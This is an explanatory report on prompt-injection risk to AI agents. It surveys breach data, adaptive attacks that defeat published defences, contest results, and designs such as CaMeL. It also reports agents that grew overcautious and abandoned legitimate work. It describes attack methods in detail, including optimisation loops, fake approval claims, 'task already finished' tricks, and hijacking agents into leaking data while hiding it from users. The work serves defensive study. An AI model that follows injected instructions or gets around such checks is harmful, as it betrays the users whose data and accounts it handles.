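Many of the AI incidents in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) had conventional causes. The two most common, at 27 per cent each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised applications, plug-ins or connections between programs. Prompt injection incidents cost an average of $5.89 million, but that average probably rests on few cases. About 126 organisations, 21 per cent of the sample, had an AI incident, so even the two most common causes would account for only about 34 each. IBM and the Ponemon Institute, which did the research, estimated costs from interviews, not financial records. IBM also sells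 products that the report associates with lower costs.

Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Increased Cybersecurity Risks Following AI Adoption* describes a survey of 2,000 IT decision makers that Sapio Research conducted for Fastly, which sells web security and delivery services. Organisations that had built AI into their core processes reported 135 per cent higher incident costs than the others and took 80 days longer to recover.

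This correlation does not show that AI caused the extra cost. Large companies use AI more, as the UK figures show, and also have more customers, more data and more complicated systems to restore. Companies that depend heavily on online services may both adopt AI early and lose more during an outage. Some companies may have bought AI tools in response to an expensive incident. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare companies of similar size and type before and after they adopted AI. The number of incidents in Fastly's survey stayed flat from one year to the next.

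In Fastly's survey, 34 per cent of respondents whose organisations had embraced AI said that attackers exploiting the organisation's AI tools had contributed to its latest incident. This evidence is more direct because it concerns a specific event, though it still relies on the respondents' own diagnosis.

IBM, by contrast, found that organisations using AI and automation extensively in security had average breach costs of $4 million, against $5.93 million for those that used none. The better-run security teams may have bought these tools first, so this correlation doesn't prove that AI protects organisations, just as Fastly's comparison doesn't prove that AI is dangerous.

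Verizon has the broadest evidence, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from nearly a hundred contributors. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31 per cent of cases, phishing in 16 per cent and abusing stolen credentials in 13 per cent. The US government keeps a list of flaws known to be under attack. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these, down from 38 per cent, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. The typical organisation also had 50 per cent more of them to fix. So for most victims in 2025, slow patching was a larger problem than attackers deceiving AI assistants, although investigators may have recorded some AI-related breaches under other categories.

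The UK's overall figures don't show a surge either. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that 43 per cent of businesses suffered a breach or attack in 2025-26, the same as the year before. But most of these surveys cover a period before many organisations had given agents much access.

### Attackers who use AI

IBM also reports that one in four organisations hit by a malicious attack faced an AI-driven one, at an average cost of about $6 million. Another 11 per cent could not tell whether the attacker had used AI. Deepfakes and other impersonation made up 45 per cent of the AI-driven attacks. These attacks are a separate problem from insecure adoption, because a criminal can imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone to a company that uses no AI.

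Verizon worked with Anthropic to examine 793 people or groups who had misused Claude for hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, most of them well known. For the median technique, 55 malicious programs or hacking tools already did the same thing, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved rare techniques. Anthropic rated less than 1 per cent of the attackers as high or critical risk.

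Phishing made up 44 per cent of the methods these attackers asked about for getting into a system, yet its share of real breaches has barely changed in several years. AI may make phishing emails more fluent without making them more successful against organisations, though Verizon's data would not show an increase in fraud against individuals. Exploiting software flaws, which made up 32 per cent of the entry methods, is more worrying because it is already the leading cause of breaches. In a related study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out more for how they coordinated the stages of an attack than for their technical skill.

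Most of this evidence predates the increase in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these incidents are thought to involve AI.

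This makes existing gaps riskier to leave open. If attackers can test many organisations cheaply and keep trying, they are more likely to find a weak password or an exposed agent, and 43 days is a long time to leave a known flaw unfixed. However, the NCSC said the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

### Who gains from speed and who bears the loss

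The gap persists partly because the people who gain from quick adoption do not bear all of the risk. A software company that adds an AI feature early may win customers, and a manager who introduces an agent gets credit for the time it saves. If the agent leaks data, much of the loss falls on customers and the security staff who have to investigate. An employee who pastes code into a personal chatbot finishes sooner, but the employer takes the risk. Regulators only partly correct this. In IBM's study, about one in five organisations with a shadow AI incident paid a fine.

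Some survey findings are consistent with these incentives, though surveys don't measure them directly. The World Economic Forum says the market's push for new AI features often outpaces security readiness. A year earlier, IBM accused organisations of skipping security "in favor of do-it-now AI adoption", as quoted in American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*.

Security teams often become involved late because nobody needs their permission to start using AI. A new supplier usually requires a contract and a payment, either of which can prompt a security review, but AI can arrive through an update to existing software, a browser extension or a free account. Palmer explains that responsibility for agents is also divided among software engineers, infrastructure staff and security teams. In Fastly's survey, 51 per cent of organisations that had embraced AI reported confusion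 over who handles incidents.

By the time the security team hears about an AI agent, staff may already rely on it. The team then has to argue for removing something useful because of a loss that has not happened. If the team were involved earlier, it could choose the agent's permissions at the start, which is easier than taking them away later.

Organisations have some reason to act, since the average breach in IBM's study cost $4.99 million. In a follow-up, 85 per cent of organisations that knew about the newest AI models' hacking abilities planned to spend more on security. IBM contrasts this with 64 per cent in the original study, but the higher figure covers only the 356 organisations that answered the follow-up and knew about these models. Plans to spend more are also weak evidence that anyone will restrict an agent that a business unit likes.

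### Whether slower adoption would reduce the harm

The NCSC's warning of a wave of AI breaches draws on the history of SQL injection. David C writes that those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites.

He warns of a similar wave only if developers fail to design for prompt injection, and he doesn't estimate how likely or large it would be. If he is right about the timing, the small number of known losses so far offers limited reassurance, because the worst period for SQL injection came after the technology was widespread. The comparison is imperfect because SQL injection flaws were scattered across separately maintained websites, while a few large companies run many of today's AI assistants and can repair a flaw for all their customers at once, as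 Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

An organisation that postpones all use until prompt injection has a fix like parameterised queries for SQL injection may wait indefinitely. David C gives narrower advice, that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the risk left after careful design. That could rule out an agent that reads strangers' emails and makes payments, while allowing one that summarises public documents.

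Some critics of slowing AI adoption think the problem is the access agents are given. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. IBM's data on badly configured cloud services and compromised plug-ins support this, as does the Cline case, where most of the weaknesses were ordinary. The remedy would then be to fix access, whatever the pace of adoption. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface*, reports that the security company Sophos wants organisations to apply least privilege to agents as they would to human users.

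But amplification can make a tolerable problem serious. A stranger who emails an employee can't exploit the employee's access to files they never open, unless an assistant like the one in EchoLeak searches those files. Only 46 per cent of the organisations in IBM's study said they secured the credentials of machines and agents in their AI systems. Until an organisation has done this, the access an agent would inherit is itself a reason to delay connecting it.

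A second objection is that defenders need AI too. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 77 per cent of organisations used it for cybersecurity, and 86 per cent of Splunk's respondents said it had helped them detect problems faster. AI can also find software flaws before attackers do, but this helps only if somebody fixes them. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw-reporting programmes that closed because they could not keep up with submissions. IBM found that more than half of organisations used agents to detect and contain threats, while only 18 per cent used them to manage vulnerabilities.

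Two-thirds of SANS's respondents said AI-generated advice had misled them at least once in the past year. A company can slow one use of AI without slowing another. For example, it can use AI to look for flaws in its code without giving a sales assistant access to everyone's email.

Delaying adoption also has drawbacks. Staff lose the time that a useful tool would have saved, and the World Economic Forum warns that too many controls create friction. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs trying to restrict agents that have too many privileges while keeping them useful. A general ban may also send employees to personal accounts, where the company has even less control. An approved tool with limited access avoids some of these problems, and the organisation can extend the tool's permissions once it knows who monitors it and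 how to switch it off.

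## Tests of defences that rely on the model or a filter

When an agent reads text from strangers, its first protection is usually the model's training or a filter that screens the text. These defences often look almost perfect when tested against a fixed list of known attacks, but they do much worse when an attacker can study them and keep trying. Even so, the strongest models of late 2026 resist many attacks that worked a year earlier.

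### How the four defences work

The simplest defence is to mark untrusted text. Spotlighting uses special markers, or changes the outside text itself, to show the model which passages to trust. A related method, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it. Both methods change only the model's input, so a company can use them with a model it did not build.

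A developer can also train the model to rank instructions by source, following the priorities that the role markers are meant to signal. For StruQ, researchers trained a model to respond to contexts containing injections as if the injections were absent. For Meta SecAlign, they trained a model to prefer answers that serve the user over answers that follow the injection.

A filter is usually a small separate model, trained on harmless text and known attacks, that blocks anything it classifies as an injection. The EchoLeak email got past one such filter, Microsoft's XPIA. Filters often have to classify a passage without access to the user's request, even though the same sentence can be harmless in one task and an attack in another.

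The fourth method is adversarial training. A red team of people or programs attacks the model on the developer's behalf, and the developer then trains the model to resist the injections that worked.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences, some of them against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which are tuned against the particular defence. In the basic loop, the attacker proposes some text, tries it, scores the result and uses the score to write a better version. Depending on the defence, the researchers ran this loop with mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrote the best attempts, or human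 testers.

| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marking or repeating text | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Optimised instructions to the model | 96 to 98% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Training | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
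| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Earlier figures had been much lower. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks. Nasr and colleagues also got rates as low as 1 per cent when they ran AgentDojo's own fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

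More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. The researchers compared the two approaches on a subset of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one.

These rates are for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. A rate of 96 per cent means that the search eventually found a working attack for 96 per cent of the test cases, though many earlier attempts may have failed. In the tests of filters, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score after each try, which a criminal may not get. The tests differed from one defence to another, so PIGuard's 71 per cent does not mean it is the best of the 12. Five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL, a rival defence that works outside the model, so they had an interest in the results. But the researchers published examples of the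 attacks, which others can check.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add. Most of the injections that Google found on the public web were unsophisticated.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

The attacks in a published test worked against some model when the researchers collected them. Developers can then train later models on the same or similar attacks, so if few of them succeed, that may show only that the model recognises them. A real attacker chooses the wording after the developer has finished the defence. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues argue that even a strong test that fails to break a defence does not prove it secure.

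Fixed attacks are sometimes enough to defeat a defence. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds on nine open models in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Without a defence, the models followed between 82 and 100 per cent of the injections. Six common defences, including Spotlighting and a keyword filter, made little difference. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity just before a tool call worked better, but it needs the same adaptive testing as the other defences before anyone relies on it.

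### More attacks, weaker training

If training on a fixed list isn't enough, a developer could use an automated attacker to find thousands of new injections. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on a bigger collection gives a better defence. The researchers ran two attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models. They then trained copies of each model on the attacks that worked, either by reinforcement learning or by having the model imitate correct behaviour. Finally, they tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks and recorded the worst result for each copy.

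| Model and training method | Attacks collected: RL-Hammer / PISmith | Tasks hijacked out of 40: RL-Hammer / PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 / 7,132 | 11 / 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 / 7,132 | 6 / 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 / 1,783 | 10 / 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 1,671 / 1,783 | 6 / 8 |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on more attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on fewer. This is limited evidence that training on more attacks makes an agent easier to hijack, because the two collections for the Llama model were almost the same size and its results differed by only one or two tasks. The Qwen collections did differ in size, but the larger one gave a worse result with one training method and a slightly better result with the other. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same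 prompt injection*, adds that the researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them.

The study is more convincing on why extra attacks may add little. Once a tool found a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished, it tended to reuse that trick in different words. By the researchers' measure, both collections added few new techniques after an early point. A developer's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks is therefore hard to assess without knowing how many different techniques those attacks used.

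Training also made the agents less useful. The original Qwen model completed 61.9 per cent of ordinary tasks, while the trained copies completed between 49.5 and 60.8 per cent. For the Llama model, the rate fell from 40.2 per cent to between 15.5 and 29.9 per cent. An agent that stops whenever it sees something suspicious will resist many attacks but also abandon legitimate work.

PIPETTE, a system designed by He and colleagues, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to keep working. Their Qwen agent completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks than the original. With about 250 tries per task, attackers still hijacked up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks, depending on the model.

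*PISmith* (2026), the paper on the tool of that name, describes how OpenAI trains its attacker, GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacks. As those models become more resistant, GPT-Red has to keep finding new weaknesses. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 and reported that GPT-5.6 had several times fewer failures than the previous model on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, with no measurable loss of general ability.

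### Public competitions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025 with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, a successful attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing it in the agent's reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

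These percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and most attempts were never submitted. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, about 13 per cent succeeded. The contest also gave attackers more information than they would normally have, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger, but they couldn't draw the agent into a longer exchange.

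Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models do much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude follow fewer than 1 per cent of attacks carried over from the contest. This figure comes from replaying attacks that people wrote against other models, so it cannot be compared directly with the 2025 rates. Gray Swan's next contest will last three weeks and target complete agent products.

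### What developers report about their newest models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model. The results below come from several tests, and rates from different tests are not comparable.

| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser agent, each attempt, without added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% |
| The same test with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% |
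| Anthropic, 129 browser scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI, direct attacks written by GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0.05% |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |

The Opus 4.8 figures, which come from the technology news site VentureBeat, show how much of a product's resistance can come from safeguards added around the model. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zero for Opus 5, but Anthropic and its testers chose the 129 scenarios, so they are not a random sample of real attacks. Even if they were, a result of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

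Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but also mentions one way the model got worse. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that users paste in. Ranking instructions by source is difficult here because a stranger's email pasted into a request arrives as part of the user's own message. Small models are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

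The GPT-5.6 results come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The very low rate for direct attacks is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-Red wrote the test attacks and had also helped train the model. The indirect rates are more relevant to an agent that reads mail or web pages. Luna had the lowest indirect rate of the three but did worst in Nakibly and Babo's replay of real attacks from GitHub, so a company choosing between models could reach opposite conclusions from the two tests. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as much more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, but jailbreaks are a different problem from indirect injection.

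Tests by outside researchers show even wider differences between models. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), injections aimed at models writing compliance documents succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 per cent against the much older GPT-4o, and 84 to 90 per cent against three small open models. Claude almost never obeyed an injection that told it to drop its task or leak data. Other attacks raised its average, probably those that put false statements into the document. Attacks of that kind succeeded against GPT-4o every time.

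Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that the newest models' low scores mean the problem is nearly solved. They built 100 simulated tasks in which the attacker wants something harmless but unrelated to the user's request, such as making an agent that is booking a tutor also record a health measurement. They used harmless goals because a model may refuse to steal a password when it recognises theft, yet be no better at ignoring strangers' instructions. Several teams of AI agents then searched for injections, sharing notes and their best results.

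This attacker reliably misled even models that had scored well in the public contest. The researchers had switched off the protections that Google adds outside its Gemini models, so the results do not describe Google's finished products. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted very few attacks. All the models did worse when a more capable model ran the attack, so a model that scores well today could score badly next year, even if it is unchanged. Outsiders who test with public tools may also get misleadingly good results, because the only openly available attacker of this type that the researchers could run had very little success, even against older models.

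### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A low success rate offers limited protection if attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

At a success rate of 1 per cent, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
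|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Attempts often aren't independent, because the result of one can help predict the result of the next. In another article, VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would have been 98 per cent, but the rate reached only 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were easy to attack and others were almost impossible. Safeguards lowered the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent, so they protected much less against repeated attempts than the Opus 4.8 figures might suggest. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

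An average success rate can hide differences between scenarios. A rate of 1 per cent could mean that an attack works every time in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. Repeating the attack in any of those 99 would not help the attacker. But if many companies use the same assistant in the same way, an email that works against one could work against all of them.

The formula can also understate the danger, because attackers learn from failure. They may not see how a victim's agent responds, but they can often practise on their own copy of the product, as Khan did before reporting the flaw in Cline. Defenders can learn too by blocking a suspicious sender or repairing a weakness after the first failed attempts. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so neither side's learning changed the overall success rate much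 during those few weeks.

### Whether the weakness is permanent

The NCSC's David C doubted that a complete fix was possible because there is no boundary between instructions and data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a perfect boundary would not be enough. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent may not know whether the approval is real. If it ignored all such statements, it would be safe but would also reject real approvals.

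Their argument has six steps:

1. Whether an agent should act depends on facts about the request, such as who made it and who authorised it.
2. The agent cannot verify all of these facts before it has to decide.
3. An attacker can therefore sometimes give the agent exactly the same information as a legitimate request would.
4. With the same information, the agent must act with the same probability, p, in both cases.
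5. It then carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of the two errors has a probability of 50 per cent or more.
6. Attackers can keep inventing new claims, while each method of checking covers only some of them. An agent working without human help will therefore always face this trade-off somewhere.

Steps 4 and 5 are simple mathematics and hard to dispute, so the argument depends more on steps 2 and 3. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that such indistinguishable cases exist in every system. If the agent can look up the approval in a trusted record, it can tell the two refund requests apart and the proof does not apply. Step 6 is a prediction about how often such a lookup will be possible.

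Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, attacked agents with false data instead of instructions and found serious flaws in products including Claude in Chrome, Claude Code and Codex. A model trained only to ignore instructions in outside text could still act on false data.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for something like a summary, and the attacker wanted the assistant to send a reply. Ordinary emails with a false claim of permission succeeded in 0.67 per cent of cases. When another model could revise each email over several rounds, the attack succeeded in 96.7 per cent of cases, mostly by inventing evidence that the user had already agreed. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases. Two injection filters did no better, or only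 slightly better, than chance at distinguishing emails with a false claim of permission from similar emails without one.

The set-up made the attack easier because the assistant's instructions told it to send appropriate replies without asking the user. A mail program could also have checked its records to see whether the user had written the quoted message. Clear limits helped in another of their tests, where an email thread mixed a permitted request with a forbidden one. GPT-5.4 carried out the forbidden request in 34 per cent of cases, but never when the user had said that messages to outsiders needed approval.

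One reply to the argument is that people can be deceived too. The proof is not specific to language models, so it also applies to a clerk who receives the same refund email. The researchers asked for test emails that "would fool a careful human reader". Companies still employ clerks and manage the risk by phoning to confirm large payments, limiting what one person can approve and accepting some fraud. The comparison has limits, because an attacker cannot practise on a copy of the clerk, and a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next, whereas thousands of customers may use the same model.

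The other reply is that an imperfect defence can be worth having. If attempts are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker needs an average of 100 attempts to succeed once. At 0.1 per cent, the average is 1,000. Each extra attempt takes effort and gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. That may be enough to send a criminal back to ordinary phishing. It is less reassuring if the agent can make large payments, because sending 1,000 emails costs little.

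## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived model can do

Even if a patient attacker can eventually deceive a model, a developer can still limit what the deceived model can do. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", for this purpose. The first version of their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, appeared in March 2025, and a conference version followed in 2026. In CaMeL, one model plans the work, another reads untrusted text, and an ordinary program checks every action before it happens.

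### Two models and a program between them

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. The surrounding program stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables, which the privileged model can use without receiving their contents.

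Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a gap that CaMeL's designers found in this arrangement. A hostile email could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the privileged model would use it without checking it. CaMeL therefore has the privileged model write its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter, which runs this program, labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against policies written in advance.

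Suppose a user asks: "Send the document Bob asked for in his last mail to the address he gave." Simplified, the plan would look like this:

```
mail     = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
title    = quarantined_model("Which document does he want?", mail)
address  = quarantined_model("Which address does he give?", mail,
                             format=email_address)
document = find_document(title)
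send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The privileged model writes all five steps before any software opens the mail. As the interpreter runs them, it would attach labels roughly like these:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `mail` | Bob's message, so untrusted | The user and Bob |
| `title` | The mail, by way of the quarantined model | The user and Bob |
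| `address` | The mail, by way of the quarantined model | The user and Bob |
| `document` | The user's files, selected with a title from the mail | Whoever the user has shared it with |

For example, the policy might say that the assistant must ask before sending a file unless the recipient is a trusted contact who is allowed to read it. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may be deceived, but it can return only a title and an address. No step in the plan forwards a mailbox, and the privileged model never reads the instruction, so the instruction cannot lead it to add one.

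A false address is harder to deal with. If the email gives the attacker's address instead of Bob's, the quarantined model returns it in the correct format and the plan continues. The interpreter then finds that the address came from an email and is not a trusted contact, so it stops and asks the user. The 2023 design would have sent the document to the attacker.

However, the user would get the same question if Bob had changed jobs and written from a new address. CaMeL can trace an address to its source but can't verify that it is the right one. If the user approves the attacker's address, the attacker receives the document.

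### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text may affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add one. Protection against false addresses and leaked files comes from the policies. Without them, an attacker can still change the values the plan uses.

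CaMeL doesn't check whether the text it handles is true. If the user asks for a summary of an email, a hostile email can still distort the summary. CaMeL also trusts the user's entire request, including any text the user has pasted into it.

Some requests undo CaMeL's protection. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, which let whoever wrote the file choose among them. Two attacks succeeded this way when the researchers had switched the policies off.

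Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the labelling. In one example, a program starts with a public marker that means "rich" and clears it only if the customer's balance is low. Clearing the marker would label it as secret, but the program skips that step if the balance is high, so the marker stays public and reveals the high balance. An attacker who can't reach the privileged model can't simply tell it to write such a program, so this is probably a smaller danger than a false address. But CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its labels catch every leak, and its designers called formalising it a "crucial direction" for future work.

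The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hostile instruction, and a coordinating agent passed the summary to a third agent to send. The third agent treated the coordinator's whole message as a request from its user, so it added a step to its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

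The researchers' fix sends instructions and data between agents separately. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. The gap between agents is a real weakness, but the standard attacks rarely exploited it.

### Tasks completed and the cost in computation

According to Willison, the designers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the simulated tasks in AgentDojo. Schmidt Sciences, a funder of the work, says in *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that CaMeL could still handle most of its intended tasks. Other researchers who ran the released code got much lower completion rates. The table includes results from Choi and colleagues, *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026).

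| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, strictest setting, GPT-5.2 | 36.5%, against 86.5% with no defence | None of 108 false-data attacks |
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | None of 629 |
| *AgentSys* | 30.0% | None |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies on | 37.5% | None |

*SecureClaw*, *AgentSys* and *The LLMbda Calculus* present rival systems, so their researchers benefit if CaMeL looks impractical. The set-ups also differed from the original, and Choi and colleagues, for example, extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user. But four teams found that CaMeL left most tasks unfinished. The policies seem to be a large part of the reason, because CaMeL completed about twice as many banking tasks when Garby and colleagues turned the policies off.

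The perfect security scores are less informative than they look. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with no added defence followed only 0.2 per cent of AgentDojo's 935 ordinary injections, so CaMeL had little to improve. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that such benchmarks use only fixed attacks. CaMeL's design is the better argument for it. The privileged model finishes its plan before the mail is opened, so nothing an attacker writes in the mail can add a step to that plan.

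AgentDojo may also understate how much useful work CaMeL prevents. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. In real work, an agent with a fixed plan cannot adapt if a program is missing or a service has changed.

CaMeL also needs more computation, because its models read and write more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Willison notes that the quarantined model has an easier job, so it could be a small model on the user's own computer, which might reduce the added expense. That would also keep the contents of the mail away from the company that runs the privileged model.

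### Simpler rules for the same request

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents that do less but are harder to misuse. Three of CaMeL's designers, Edoardo Debenedetti, Daniel Fabian and Florian Tramèr, also worked on this paper. Its main principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Some of the patterns suit Bob's request better than others.

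| Pattern | How it works | Effect on Bob's request |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It could open Bob's mail for the user, but not take an address from it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything | The mail can't add a step, but can supply a false address |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each item and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | It could help find the document; a hostile file could at worst get itself chosen |
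| Dual LLM | The planning model uses values without seeing them | A false address still gets through |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program for the task | A false address gets through unless the program's values have labels and policies, as in CaMeL |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's words once it has turned them into an action | No help, because the hostile text is in the mail |

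Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the assistant should rarely choose its actions based on a stranger's mail. This fits the finding that CaMeL lost much of its usefulness because of its policies. But a fixed plan without policies would not prevent Bob's document from being sent to a false address.

David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. After opening Bob's mail, the assistant could do only what Bob is allowed to do. It could fetch a document that the user had already shared with Bob, but not the user's private files. An attacker writing as a stranger would gain nothing, since a stranger has no access. But people often ask for documents because they don't have access to them, and the rule would block those requests even when the user wants to grant them.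 Bob also has no right to send mail in the user's name, so the user would have to approve that step separately.

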